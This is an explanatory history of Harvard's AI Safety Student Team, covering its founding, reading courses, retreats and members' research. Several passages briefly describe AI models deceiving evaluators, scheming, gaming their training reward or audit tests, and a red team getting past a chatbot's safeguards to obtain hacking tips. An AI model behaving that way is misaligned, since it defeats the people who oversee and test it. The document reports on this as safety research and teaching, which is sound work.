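# The Harvard AI Safety Student Team: history and programs

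## How the group began, grew and changed its name

The AI Safety Student Team (AISST) is a group of Harvard undergraduates and graduate students who study and work on catastrophic risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Students founded it in spring 2022 as the Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST), and its web address still uses the old name. On its homepage, AISST calls itself "a community of technical and policy researchers at Harvard". Much of its work is teaching, and every semester it runs one introductory reading course on technical research and another on policy. Members also meet weekly, host outside speakers and share an office in Harvard Square. The group was still recruiting in early 2026, with a February deadline for the spring round of its *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*.

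AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Much of the technical research concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. Developers train modern systems on examples and feedback rather than writing out their behavior line by line, so the systems can develop habits that nobody chose. For this reason, the group has a strong interest in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output.

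A catastrophic risk is a danger of harm to whole societies, or worse. AISST's *Our Mission* describes several ways AI could cause such harm. People could use it to design more potent chemical or biological weapons. Societies could hand so many decisions to machines that humans lose control of events. An AI system could also learn goals in training that conflict with human values, and turn against humanity. Existential risk is the extreme case, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses its future. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, took up existential risk early. Many of HAIST's first members came to the group through the movement's books and courses.

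### The founding

The Harvard Crimson calls Alexander "Xander" Davies, of Harvard's class of 2023, the group's founder. Davies told the newspaper in March 2023 that he decided to start the group after he began doing machine learning research and came across arguments that "increasingly powerful AI systems might pose serious risks to humanity". He wanted to build the intellectual community he had lacked when he first became interested in the subject. He credited Fiona Pollack and Trevor Levin, among others, with making the group possible.

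In a joint statement to the Crimson, Davies and his deputy director, Max Nadeau, wrote that developers had made AI systems more powerful much faster than anyone had learned to understand them or make them reliable. They feared that stronger systems might learn to deceive the people who evaluate them. Nadeau added that competing companies or militaries may deploy dangerous models early for fear of falling behind.

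Harvard already had student outreach on effective altruism and on existential risk. Davies thought a club for AI safety alone would have a clearer mission and could also include people who did not share the motives of effective altruists. A student could join out of interest in the problem without ever deciding what they thought about doing the most good.

The club nevertheless grew out of that older outreach. For a semester beforehand, organizers had handed out *The Precipice*, philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk, and run reading groups and weekly dinners. Davies then emailed individual invitations to people he and others knew to be interested in AI safety. Most of them had read the book, taken the Arete Fellowship (an introductory course on effective altruism) or taken part in AGI Safety Fundamentals, researcher Richard Ngo's reading curriculum on alignment. He followed up with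 everyone he invited, and nearly all joined.

That acceptance rate is very high, but it is a poor guide to how a new club would do with strangers. Davies gave much of the credit to the earlier outreach, so a student organizer elsewhere who copied the emails but skipped the semester of dinners might get a different result.

### Dinner and silent reading

HAIST met on Mondays from 5:30 to 7:30 p.m. People ate and talked, read in silence, and then discussed what they had read. Reading took up about half the meeting. Davies or another organizer picked the material each week, usually a research paper or some forum posts. Organizers printed most of it and assigned no homework.

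Davies had students do the reading during meetings because those who haven't read beforehand tend to skip a reading group, or have little to add if they come. Free dinner in a convenient place removed another excuse to stay away. Meetings also became easy to plan, since an organizer only had to choose good texts. Davies also liked being in a room full of people reading quietly about alignment.

To join, a student had to be considering a career in alignment. This screened roughly for intentions, and members' knowledge of the subject varied widely. Davies did not consider that a problem, because he thought a well-chosen paper was useful to almost everyone and explaining a hard idea to an eager newcomer was good practice. He cared more that everyone took the subject seriously, and he advised other universities to set a similar requirement even if it left them with only about five people.

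The first semester's readings began with overviews of the field and then covered how transformers, the network design behind large language models, work internally. The group also read about eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report its internal information truthfully, and about gridworlds, small simulated environments in which researchers test for unsafe behavior. Davies did not consider this a curriculum and suspected that the topics mattered less than the people in the group, though he thought the format probably depended on having a few members who knew the field well enough to choose the texts. Researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center also gave talks. He found these enjoyable but not essential, and useful mainly for showing newer members that people do this work for a living.

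He attributed some of the success to logistics. He messaged most members before most meetings, especially those who might not otherwise come, and asked people to tell him if they would miss a week. He also made slides, booked an attractive room and made sure the food was good.

The group deliberately focused its website and meetings on research, with little general talk about existential risk. Davies wanted members to see AI safety as one of the most interesting problems as well as one of the most important. He expected this emphasis to attract more people and to give members skills and legitimacy that would help them find jobs in the field. It was also better for morale, because members could feel they were working to prevent something frightening instead of only discussing it.

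Davies was judging his own club after about three months, with nothing to compare it to. A little more evidence came at the end of 2022, when organizers of HAIST and its partner group, MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), published *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*. By then they had begun using in-meeting reading in much larger introductory courses. They reported, again from their own impressions, that comprehension and discussion were far better than with assigned reading, and they saw no sign that the longer meetings tired people out. Many more participants dropped out at MIT, and the organizers listed a dislike of the reading-group format, a late start and the lack of an office among the possible causes.

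### Members and leaders

There are few public counts of the group's membership, and each covers something slightly different. Davies and the Crimson give counts, as does *Strategic Planning*, Harvard Magazine's March 2024 profile of Naomi Bashkansky, who directed the group's technical programs. The largest count is in an undated AISST notice to membership applicants. The notice has an April deadline and was online by November 2025, so the count is from spring 2025 at the latest.

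| When | Members | Whom the figure covers | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2022 | 15 or more | Active members | Davies |
| March 2023 | 35 | Harvard and MIT students | The Harvard Crimson |
| March 2024 | About 60 | Undergraduate and graduate students | Harvard Magazine |
| Spring 2025 at the latest | About 95 | Students at six Harvard schools | AISST |

The group clearly grew a great deal, but the exact multiple means little because the counts may not cover the same kinds of members. Davies counted active members, whereas the 95 may include people who seldom take part. The 2023 figure includes MIT students, and in a late 2022 update the organizers described even the original group as about 15 Harvard and MIT students. The Crimson separately counted about 50 people who were taking a course with the group but weren't members. With them included, the group reached about 85 people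 in March 2023.

The membership requirements have also changed. In 2022, a student qualified by thinking about a career, and the early group had no introductory course it could require. Applicants should now normally have finished one of the two introductory courses, technical or policy, which last about eight weeks. AISST also warns applicants that it has "a high bar for membership" and expects members to stay engaged.

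Davies and Nadeau, who were director and deputy director in March 2023, were due to graduate that year. A year later Gabriel Wu was director. Wu told Harvard Magazine that he had been heading for an academic career until Bashkansky argued that people with their abilities had a duty to do work that could change things. A review of members' summer research (AISST, 2024) lists Nikola Jurković as Wu's deputy. Both belonged to the class of 2025, so others have presumably taken over since, though the group's homepage doesn't name its leaders.

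Some members below the directors have held narrower posts. ERA's list of research fellows, *Our Fellows*, describes Carson Ezell, a Harvard philosophy undergraduate, as the group's policy research lead. On his *mentorship* page, Claudio Mayrink Verdun, a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard's engineering school, says he is the group's technical development lead and mentors students on their projects. Neither page is dated, so these may be past roles.

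### From HAIST to AISST

The group does not explain when or why it changed its name from HAIST to AISST in its mission statement, course pages or notice to applicants, so the date has to be inferred from usage. The Crimson called it HAIST in March 2023, as did Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the group's main known funder, in its record of a November 2023 grant for office space. Harvard Magazine was calling it AISST by March 2024, and the group used the new name on its spring 2024 course page, *Technical AI Safety Fellowship*.

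The group therefore most likely changed its name between November 2023 and March 2024. The March 2024 limit is firm, but the November 2023 limit is less certain because it relies on the grant record, and a funder can keep using a group's old name after the group has dropped it. Without that record, the change could have happened as early as March 2023.

The name HAIST is not a reliable way to date the group's pages. The spring 2024 course page invites applicants who have already read the whole curriculum to ask about other ways of "getting involved with HAIST". The spring 2026 page still had the same sentence, but on the matching page for the policy course the name had been changed to AISST.

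### A wider mission

In 2022, Davies had the narrow aim of steering Harvard undergraduates, especially technical ones, into careers in AI safety research. He pictured the group's activities as a funnel into research jobs, and planned to design programs around particular jobs because they require different skills and credentials.

The group's present mission is to "reduce catastrophic risks from AI through research, education, and capacity building", wording it was already using in its 2024 review of summer research. The mission no longer mentions undergraduates or technical careers, but both remain part of the group's work. "Capacity building" in this field usually means finding and training more people, and the group still promises applicants connections to OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and other employers. The tone has changed more. Davies kept talk of existential risk in the background,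 while the mission statement now prominently mentions AI-designed weapons and the defeat of humanity and closes with a well-known public statement on the risk of extinction.

HAIST began working on policy within months of its founding. In fall 2022, HAIST and MAIA ran two weekly reading groups on AI governance, meaning the rules and institutions that control how people build and use AI. Fifteen people started and 14 stayed. The reading groups were much smaller than that semester's technical courses, which also drew graduate students and postdocs and relied mostly on PhD students to lead discussions. In March 2023, Stephen Casper, an MIT graduate student and HAIST member, told the Crimson that much of the group's work was about keeping research and governance from being "so badly outpaced by technology". A year later, Harvard Magazine described policy research and technical research as the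 two halves of what members do.

AISST's ties with the law school appear to have come later. Harvard Law School's *Student Orgs & Journals* lists an October 2024 lunch talk by Jason Green-Lowe on federal AI legislation, part of a speaker series that AISST ran with the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, a Harvard research center. The two ran another series in spring 2025, according to the center's *Student Leaders In AI*. The Harvard Law Artificial Intelligence Association's *Getting into AI law and policy* puts the AISST courses near the top of its recommendations for students who want to enter the field.

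By fall 2025, Berkman Klein Center's *Get Involved @ BKC* (2025) described AISST as a community of "technical, law, and policy students". AISST's *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship*, the page for the spring 2026 course, says that past participants came from Harvard College, Harvard's law, business and government schools, and PhD programs at Harvard and MIT. However, not everyone who takes a course becomes a member. The group counts about 95 members across all of those Harvard schools but gives no breakdown, so law students could be many of them or only a few.

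## The introductory fellowships, reading groups and workshops

AISST's two introductory fellowships are small-group reading courses rather than paid research posts. A student can take both in the same semester.

### A semester in the technical fellowship

Applicants fill in a form near the start of the semester. AISST expects applicants to the technical course to know the basics of machine learning, such as stochastic gradient descent (adjusting a network in many small steps to reduce its errors) and reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding what it does well). Most participants are Harvard undergraduates, graduate students or postdocs. The group occasionally takes students from other Boston universities, and working professionals can apply, especially in summer.

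AISST reports that it has had over a hundred applicants each semester and accepted about half. Organizers sort accepted applicants into cohorts, small groups that meet weekly. They try to fit people's schedules and may also group them by experience.

A cohort meets for two hours a week in the Harvard Square office, over lunch or dinner. Participants do the reading during the meeting and have no homework, as at the 2022 member dinners. When HAIST and MAIA first ran the course together in fall 2022, organizers booked the rooms, bought the food and printed the readings so that facilitators could concentrate on the discussion.

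All but one of the facilitators that semester had done research on their group's topic. In a comment under *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, one organizer acknowledged that this high bar left most members unable to teach. AISST now uses its own members with research experience, including older undergraduates. This gives more students practice explaining the field, though a college junior will usually know less of the research than a PhD student who works on it.

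The 2022 organizers also changed readings during the program. They watched the groups that met early in the week, and if a text was poorly received, they replaced it before the later groups met. Sometimes they deliberately gave two groups different texts, but they didn't report which texts worked better.

### What the technical course teaches

Much of the course concerns how training can go wrong. Learning from human feedback, one of the topics AISST lists, is a standard way to train a chatbot. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers train the chatbot to produce answers with high predicted scores. But people can only reward what looks good to them. A system may learn to satisfy the measure without doing what its designers wanted, which researchers call specification gaming.

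Goal misgeneralization is a different failure that can happen even when the reward is correct. If developers reward a game-playing system for reaching a coin that is always at the far right of the level, the system may learn to run to the right rather than seek the coin. The mistake becomes visible only when someone moves the coin and the system runs past it. The course therefore covers how the right training method might still fail to produce the behavior developers want.

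The interpretability readings in 2022 covered three ideas about what happens inside a network:

- A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out one computation.
- Causal tracing is a way to find where a model stores a fact. Researchers scramble the input, then restore the model's internal signals piece by piece until the right answer comes back.
- Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap, which would explain why one neuron can respond to unrelated things.

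By spring 2026 the course also covered expert forecasts of AI progress, current plans for making very capable systems safe, and how well those plans work on today's models.

### What the policy course teaches

The policy fellowship has the same two-hour meetings and similar admission figures, but applicants need no background in AI policy. AISST's draft syllabus for summer 2025 begins with the causes of AI progress. Participants watch part of a video on neural networks and read a summary of Ben Buchanan's "AI triad", the idea that modern AI depends on algorithms, data and computing power. They then read parts of a 2024 analysis by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues of whether shortages of chips or data will stop developers from training ever larger models before 2030.

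The next week covers risks. Participants read parts of an international scientific report on malicious use, loss of control, job losses and the concentration of AI in a few companies. They also read Ajeya Cotra's 2021 essay on why alignment could be hard. Cotra compares people training a powerful AI to a child who has inherited a huge company and must hire an adult to run it. Some candidates want to help, some only want to please the child, and some are scheming, but all can do well in the interview.

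The third week of the course covers regulation. Jonas Schuett and colleagues compare rules, which tell a developer exactly what to do, with principles, which set an aim and leave the method open. Rules are easier to enforce but become outdated quickly when nobody yet knows the best practice. The draft also includes an explainer on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, so by summer the explainer was useful mainly as history.

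In an undated spring version of the syllabus, probably from 2024, AISST estimates that the reading takes 52 to 70 minutes in each of the first three weeks, or about half of a meeting. Participants stop partway through the longest papers to talk. The fourth week covers audits and evaluations, in which testers check whether a model has dangerous abilities and whether it is inclined to use them.

In spring 2025, the course's main questions still covered audits and hardware that could stop irresponsible actors from building powerful models. A year later, AISST had replaced both topics with questions about computing power, liability, China and overall strategy, though the readings may have changed less than the advertised questions.

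Computing power attracts regulators because chips are physical objects that they can count and track. MAIA also teaches the subject, and MIT's *Week 7* argues that control is feasible because so few companies supply AI chips. The United States has used this concentration of suppliers to restrict exports to China. The AISST course covers how well the restrictions have worked, which depends partly on how many chips China can smuggle, rent or learn to make.

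Liability would let victims sue a developer for the harm its system causes, giving the developer a financial reason to be careful. But a company can't pay more than it has, so that incentive is weakest for the catastrophes that most concern AISST. The course also considers private governance, in which bodies outside government, such as auditors or insurers, might set conditions for developers.

The broadest question AISST asks participants is which overall strategy could succeed: pausing AI development, US-led dominance or cooperative international development. A pause would give researchers more time, but only if rivals also stopped and others could check that they had. US dominance needs no agreement with China, but it requires a lead big enough for US companies to slow down when they find a problem, and pursuing that lead could speed up the race. Cooperation avoids the race but requires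 more trust or inspection than the two countries have now.

BASIS, another student AI safety group, adapted its policy syllabus from AISST's and uses the same neural network video and Buchanan paper early on.

### Who stayed in fall 2022

The only detailed retention figures come from fall 2022. HAIST and MAIA had over 230 applicants for their joint technical course and enrolled about 130 people in 13 groups. About 60 (46%) were still attending when the organizers published their *Update*. The two governance groups still had 14 of their 15 participants.

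At the technical course's rate, only about seven of those 15 would have stayed, so the gap is unlikely to be luck. But it doesn't show that policy courses retain people better. A student organizer from Stanford suggested in a comment that the governance participants were mostly people already interested in the subject. A course that enrolls 130 people will include many more who are just curious. The technical figure also combines Harvard with MIT, where dropout was much higher. The organizers didn't publish separate rates, so outsiders can't compare Harvard's technical groups alone with the governance groups.

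The organizers suggested four reasons for the losses at MIT. MAIA had no office, so its meetings moved between classrooms, while almost all of HAIST's took place in one comfortable spot. MAIA's programs also started later in the semester. Fewer MAIA participants joined with friends, and MIT students may dislike reading groups.

The late start could have hurt the MIT groups by pushing meetings into the busiest weeks. It also gave them less time to lose people before the organizers counted, so the true gap may have been larger than it looked.

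There is some evidence against a general dislike of the format. That same semester, MAIA ran a reading group on the science of deep learning with about eight active participants, although they were more experienced and probably keener. MAIA also still teaches newcomers this way. For fall 2026, its *Get Involved* describes weekly sections of about ten people with two facilitators and dinner, now held in MAIA's own office. If the format were the main problem, MAIA would probably have dropped it by now. The sections are also about the same size as in 2022, when the Stanford organizer asked whether ten was too many.

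The lack of an office and the lack of friends in the course are both plausible causes, but all four differences occurred together and no experiment separated their effects. The organizers planned to work on all four the next semester. That was sensible for a student group, but even after a big improvement, the organizers wouldn't have known which change had worked.

### What the organizers changed

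Many participants named interpretability as their favorite part of the course, but it came only in weeks seven and eight, after many others had left. The organizers regretted this and began looking for ways to move technical material earlier. The participants' preference was weaker evidence for this change than it seems, because people who were still there in week eight had already shown that they liked the course. Those who left in week three might have left even if interpretability had come earlier.

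In the comments, an organizer made a case for the old order, pointing out that any course on AI attracts people who are excited about the technology but care little about safety. Opening with several weeks on safety lets them lose interest and leave before the group has spent much effort teaching them. On this view, some dropout is useful, and opening with the most exciting technical material might keep more of these people in the course.

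The organizers' other main regret was putting too much work into beginners. They had planned to spend more time on research and machine learning skills, but got more good applicants than they expected. More than a dozen organizers each spent over ten hours a week on the courses, the office and two retreats, and they often didn't know who was doing what.

The course has also become shorter since HAIST and MAIA first extended it. The original AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum had seven 90-minute meetings, with reading at home. HAIST and MAIA expanded it to ten two-hour meetings so that people could read in the room, then planned a nine-week version. AISST's current course lasts eight weeks.

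MAIA now has its own eight-week course, which combines technical topics with policy (MAIA, *AI Safety Fundamentals*, 2026). AISST's hundred or so applicants are therefore hard to compare with the 230 who applied in fall 2022 to a program at two universities. AISST has also used the same admission figures on its policy page since at least spring 2025, so they are better read as a rough guide than as a count for any one semester. They are consistent with the roughly 50 participants The Harvard Crimson reported in spring 2023.

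Summer courses reach people outside Boston. AISST's *2024 Summer AI Safety Intro Fellowship and Socials in Boston* (2024) offered the technical and policy courses in person and online. In summer 2025, AISST cut the policy course to seven weeks and kept the technical one at eight. In-person groups met for the usual two hours with a meal. Online groups met for one hour after about an hour of reading at home, so they went without the in-meeting reading that the 2022 organizers thought had made discussions much better.

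There is little evidence for fall 2026. MAIA still told MIT students that AISST runs its policy fellowship every semester, but it listed AISST's questions from spring 2025, so MAIA may not have checked the description recently.

### After the introductory course

In 2022, full members had little to do apart from weekly meetings and retreats. Someone would suggest a paper in the group chat, often one published that week, and members would read it together. An organizer later called this a poor method that had worked by luck, and thought most of the value came from having committed people in one room. The deep learning group at MAIA, which Eric Michaud organized, gave experienced members research ideas but failed to attract new people, its original purpose. Members of a forecasting group practiced by "pastcasting", or predicting past events whose outcomes they didn't know.

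Members now discuss policy proposals as well as alignment research at their weekly meetings, and they can use the office at any hour. AISST's past guest speakers include law professors Larry Lessig and Jonathan Zittrain, computer scientist Boaz Barak and Anthropic's Chris Olah.

Bootcamps teach practical skills that a reading group can't. HAIST and MAIA planned their first for January 2023 with the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), a nonprofit that supports both groups, and aimed it at students who cared about AI safety but had little machine learning experience. MAIA and CBAI now host a bootcamp called CAMBRIA outside the semester. Students need only some Python and introductory linear algebra. They work through ARENA, a hands-on course on transformers, reinforcement learning and interpretability, and by the end they should be able to reproduce machine learning papers in code.

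### Weekends in the woods

AISST and MAIA also run a weekend retreat each semester for members and course participants. Two retreats in fall 2022 drew 85 different people, including guests from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The organizers considered the retreats unusually effective because several participants at each said they had become much more likely to pursue a career in AI safety. People often feel this way at the end of an intense weekend, and the organizers didn't report how many went on to do so.

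The April 2025 workshop took place in Essex Woods, Massachusetts. According to the *News* updates of CAIAC, a Columbia student group that attended, students also came from Boston University and Georgia Tech. The speakers included interpretability researcher David Bau of Northeastern University, Kevin Liu of OpenAI, and Sam Marks, who had organized the first technical fellowship in 2022 and by then worked at Anthropic.

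*Are we cooked?* (2026) is a Carnegie Mellon student's account of the late March 2026 workshop. In an opening session, Ross Nordby of Anthropic asked the audience to estimate the chance that AI would kill more than a billion people under various scenarios. The next day had talks, small groups and one-on-one meetings, and the student kept talking until 5 a.m. Many speakers expected AI to automate research within two or three years, and people often argued that the best place to work on AI safety was inside an AI company.

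The student had arrived very skeptical of those companies and left thinking that a job at one might be defensible. But the student also felt pushed to justify wanting an academic career, and noticed that only one speaker came from academia. The student thought people paid too much attention to superintelligence and too little to other ways AI could cause disaster, and that anyone who expects catastrophe in three or four years should be campaigning in public for regulation. Many people at the workshop agreed that regulation was desirable, but some seemed to think it unrealistic.

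This is one visiting student's view. It supports the organizers' belief that these weekends change how people think about their careers, although the student still planned to go to graduate school. It also suggests that some of the change comes from spending two days among people who mostly share one view of the future.

### Talks at Berkman Klein and a course for credit

AISST's talks with the Berkman Klein Center are less intense and cover a wider range of subjects. The center's *BKC x AISST Event Series* (2024) lists ten sessions in November 2024, six of them on the opening day. Zac Hatfield-Dodds discussed Anthropic's policy of not training or releasing models that could cause catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards are in place. Other speakers covered open-source AI, international competition, and whether victims could sue developers over large-scale harm.

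The five talks in the Berkman Klein Center's *BKC x AISST Event Series* (2025) covered topics further from catastrophic risk. Rory van Loo spoke about automated shopping assistants and the companies that try to block them, James Boyle about whether an AI could count as a person, and Joel Burke about Estonia's digital government. Bill Drexel discussed diplomacy between the US and China. Peter Salib argued that the First Amendment does not protect an AI system's output as anyone's speech, so laws against dangerous outputs would face fewer constitutional obstacles than many scholars assume. Only people with a Harvard ID could attend.

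At a later event in the series, AISST and the law school's AI association brought together Nathan Calvin, who worked on California's AI transparency law, and Fin Moorhouse, who studies what very rapid AI progress could mean. Calvin described the event in *AI Policy at the Frontier*.

Harvard students can now also study AI safety for credit. *CS 2881R* (Barak, 2025) describes a graduate-level course on the technical problems and social effects of AI. Its head teaching assistant, Roy Rinberg, reports in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course* that 274 people submitted an interest form for fall 2025 and about 70 took the class. Applicants had to reproduce an experiment on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave in many others. Students later reproduced a published result and completed a final research project, so the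 course demanded far more than an AISST fellowship does.

Barak had been a guest speaker at AISST, and at least one of the group's organizers took the class. In *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction*, by Jay, Natalia and Atticus, Jay mentions helping to run AISST and hoping to learn about threats he or she had overlooked. Neither connection means that the group helped create the course.

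## Members' research and later careers

The group has organized little research of its own. Members wrote most of their papers in university laboratories or during internships, and some authors had already moved on to full-time jobs. AISST's review of summer 2024 lists all of this work together, so the length of the list is a poor measure of the group's own output.

### The mentored projects of fall 2022

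HAIST and MAIA ran a joint research program in fall 2022. Oam Patel, then a Harvard undergraduate, organized it and paired 20 students with mentors in AI safety or governance. The organizers decided late to run it and didn't launch until the end of October. They wrote in *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* that most of the students did little research that semester.

In a comment under the post, one organizer guessed that there were six to ten projects, each with one to three students, and that almost none of the students had done research before. No results had come out yet. The organizer thought the projects were mostly valuable as training, except for a few in which a mentor had in effect taken on an assistant for an existing project. When pitching some of the others, the organizer had warned students that the work probably wouldn't help with alignment but would teach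 them how to do research.

The organizer was answering a student from the University of Southern California whose group had no experienced researchers, and advised teaching machine learning instead of running research projects. The organizer thought an hour a week from a good mentor would be enough, but students who had to invent their own projects would learn little and might stray from the subject. Most of HAIST's full members were too busy for the program. By early 2024, Naomi Bashkansky was leading the group's weekend training in machine learning.

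### Finding where a model looks up a number

The Harvard Crimson mentioned two HAIST projects in March 2023 but gave no titles. One was on locating the components of an AI system responsible for a specific behavior. This was probably an early version of *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* (Davies, Nadeau and colleagues, 2023), since the subject fits and two of the paper's three equal first authors were the group's director and deputy director. The other project was on detecting anomalous behavior, but the description is too brief to match to a paper.

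Variable binding means keeping track of which value belongs to which name. If a model reads that x is 12 and y is 30 and has to add them, it must first look up the 12. The researchers wanted to find the parts of LLaMA-13B, an open language model, that do this. They ran the model on pairs of similar problems and copied internal signals from one run into the other. Then they searched for a small set of components that passed two tests:

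- If the second problem had a different x, copying the signals should make the model answer as though x had changed.
- If the second problem only had a minus sign in place of a plus, copying should leave the answer alone, because looking up x is the same step in both.

The search picked ten of the 1,640 components. On new problems, they passed the first test 84% of the time and the second 82%. They did about as well on multiplication, which the search had never used. When the researchers used only the first, more obvious test, the search picked the wrong components, near the end of the network, and success on the second test fell to 11%. Those components probably output the final answer, which would also change when x changes.

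Davies and colleagues described their small study as ongoing work. They used 90 test examples and scored only the first digit of each answer. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) later built on the result by tracking how a model learns variable binding during training.

### Counting the summer of 2024

AISST reported that members released "over 24" papers and governance works between June 1, 2024 and the start of the fall semester, and its review describes 25. Harvard undergraduates or new graduates of the college contributed to 11 of them, and PhD students or new PhDs contributed to another five. The remaining nine had contributions from Samuel Marks, who had finished a postdoc at Northeastern and joined Anthropic, from Harvard postdoc Claudio Mayrink Verdun, or from both.

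Three of Verdun's papers are about measuring uncertainty in MRI scans. They are useful, but a reader wouldn't expect them from the description "over 24 technical AI safety papers and AI governance works". Another author, Ekdeep Singh Lubana, earned his PhD at the University of Michigan.

The count therefore measures how much the group's members published, not what the group supervised or even what members did that summer, since some of the papers were already months old. It also omits the work of several members who spent the summer in policy jobs that don't lead to publications. A paper on interpreting models that play chess and Othello is better evidence that the group matters to research, because three members, Marks, Verdun and Logan Smith, wrote it together, although they might have met without AISST.

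### What Harvard undergraduates thought of AI

*Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) came closer to being a group project than the other works on the list. The Harvard Undergraduate Association commissioned it in collaboration with AISST and two other student groups, and two of its four authors, Gabriel Wu and Nikola Jurković, were running AISST. The researchers invited every Harvard undergraduate to take the survey online in April 2024. They received 326 responses and kept 273, excluding 53 people who failed an attention check, a question that told them which box to tick.

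Of those who remained, 87.5% used generative AI. About a quarter of the users went to office hours less often or skipped more of their required reading because of it, though very few skipped lectures. Around 45% of all respondents feared that AI would harm their career plans. About 40% expected AI to surpass humans in almost all regards within 30 years, and a similar share agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

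AISST highlighted the extinction figure, which is probably somewhat high for Harvard as a whole because computer science students were overrepresented, and respondents who had taken an AI class were significantly more likely to agree with the statement. Hirabayashi and colleagues didn't think the imbalance affected their results much, but it matters more for this question than for most. It is also easy to agree with a prewritten statement. When the survey asked students to name their biggest concerns in their own words, 44 wrote about job losses and nine about extinction.

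More than half of respondents wanted more classes on AI's future effects, and the authors recommended that Harvard offer them. Boaz Barak's AI safety course began in fall 2025 and, according to Harvard's *Fall 2026* (2026), ran again a year later with sessions on the economy, regulation and self-improving AI. The course is close to what the students had asked for, but there is no sign that the survey prompted it. The survey's usage figures date from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 3, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

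### A chatbot's picture of its user

Patel contributed to a laboratory's project on what chatbots infer about the people they talk to, and was the seventh of 12 authors on the resulting paper. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied a chat version of Llama 2. They had AI models write thousands of conversations in which the imagined user had a given age, gender, education or social class. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal signals, to identify those traits. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on conversations not used in training.

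A probe can pick up information that the chatbot never uses. To check for this, the researchers pushed the internal signals toward one trait or another and asked questions whose answers might depend on that trait. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the settings in at least 93% of cases for every trait. In one test, the chatbot first offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After the researchers set the user's social class to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

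Next, 19 people tried a dashboard that showed the chatbot's guesses about them and let them change those guesses. After six turns of conversation, the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Accuracy was well below that on invented conversations, perhaps because an AI playing a woman or a teenager gives more obvious clues than a real person does. The guesses were less accurate for women than for men, but with 11 women and eight men, the difference could be due to chance. Some women also got more detailed answers after changing their gender to male on the dashboard.

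Participants liked being able to see and correct the model's guesses about them, but most were students or researchers, and Chen and colleagues tested only one model. The evidence that Llama 2 used an internal representation of its user is much stronger than the evidence that the public would want this dashboard.

### What an auditor needs to see

The third work, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), is a policy argument with no new experiment. Its equal first authors were Stephen Casper, the HAIST member from MIT, and Carson Ezell, AISST's policy research lead. They and their colleagues observed that outside auditors of the leading AI systems usually had only black-box access, meaning they could only type in questions and read the answers.

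The authors thought this was far too little. Nobody can try every possible input, so an auditor may miss a fault that only a rare phrase sets off. A developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying problem. The auditor also can't tell whether the model is safe or a separate filter is catching its bad answers, which matters if someone later removes the filter.

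White-box access lets auditors examine the model's internal workings, so they can search for weaknesses much more efficiently, or retrain the model slightly to see whether it has dangerous abilities that normally stay hidden. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see training data, documentation and the company's own test results. Companies worry that such access would leak their secrets. The researchers answered that auditors could either run any analysis they liked through a restricted connection that prevented them from copying the model, or work in a secure room under legal obligations.

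*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) favors black-box tests because they show how a system behaves and carry less risk than deeper access. However, it treats them as the minimum and does not settle when auditors need deeper access. The dispute is over who should have to provide that access, and for which systems.

Some companies have since given outsiders more access. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It has also tested the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, which an outsider couldn't do by chatting with a public model. The paper may have helped make the case for this access, but the companies had their own reasons to agree.

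### More recent work

Members have continued to publish, again mostly outside the group. Jay Chooi, who was helping to run AISST in fall 2025, wrote *Mechanisms of Subliminal Learning* with three other students for Barak's course. In subliminal learning, one model picks up a trait from another through seemingly unrelated data. For example, if a model that likes owls writes lists of numbers, a second model trained on those lists may come to like owls too. *Mechanisms of Subliminal Learning* examines how this happens, both when developers retrain a model and when they only change its prompt (Harvard, *Student Final Projects*, 2025). This matters for safety because a developer who checked the lists for harmful content would see only numbers.

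### Where former leaders work

Xander Davies was on the founding team of what is now the UK government's AI Security Institute and leads its red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. He is also a PhD student at Oxford, according to *Xander Davies*, a profile by MATS, a program that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that his team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. The team tells companies about the weaknesses it finds so that they can fix them.

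Jurković interned at the nonprofit METR in summer 2024 and now runs evaluations, studies possible threats and forecasts AI progress there, according to METR's page *Nikola Jurkovic*. Max Nadeau joined the funder Coefficient Giving in October 2023, and its page *Max Nadeau* lists him as an associate program officer for technical AI safety.

The rest went to companies that build the most capable AI models. Wu does alignment research at OpenAI, according to MATS. Marks was at Anthropic by summer 2024 and still there in April 2025, according to CAIAC. An undated career listing shows Bashkansky on OpenAI's technical staff from January 2025, but this is weaker evidence than an employer's page.

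These six were among the group's most committed people, so their careers are a poor guide to a typical member's. AISST displays the logos of organizations where members have gone on to work full time, but gives no numbers. Nobody can calculate a success rate without knowing how many members took other jobs. The 2024 review adds a few less prominent careers. Luke Bailey had started a PhD at Stanford, and Benjamin Edelman was about to take up a fellowship at the US AI Safety Institute.

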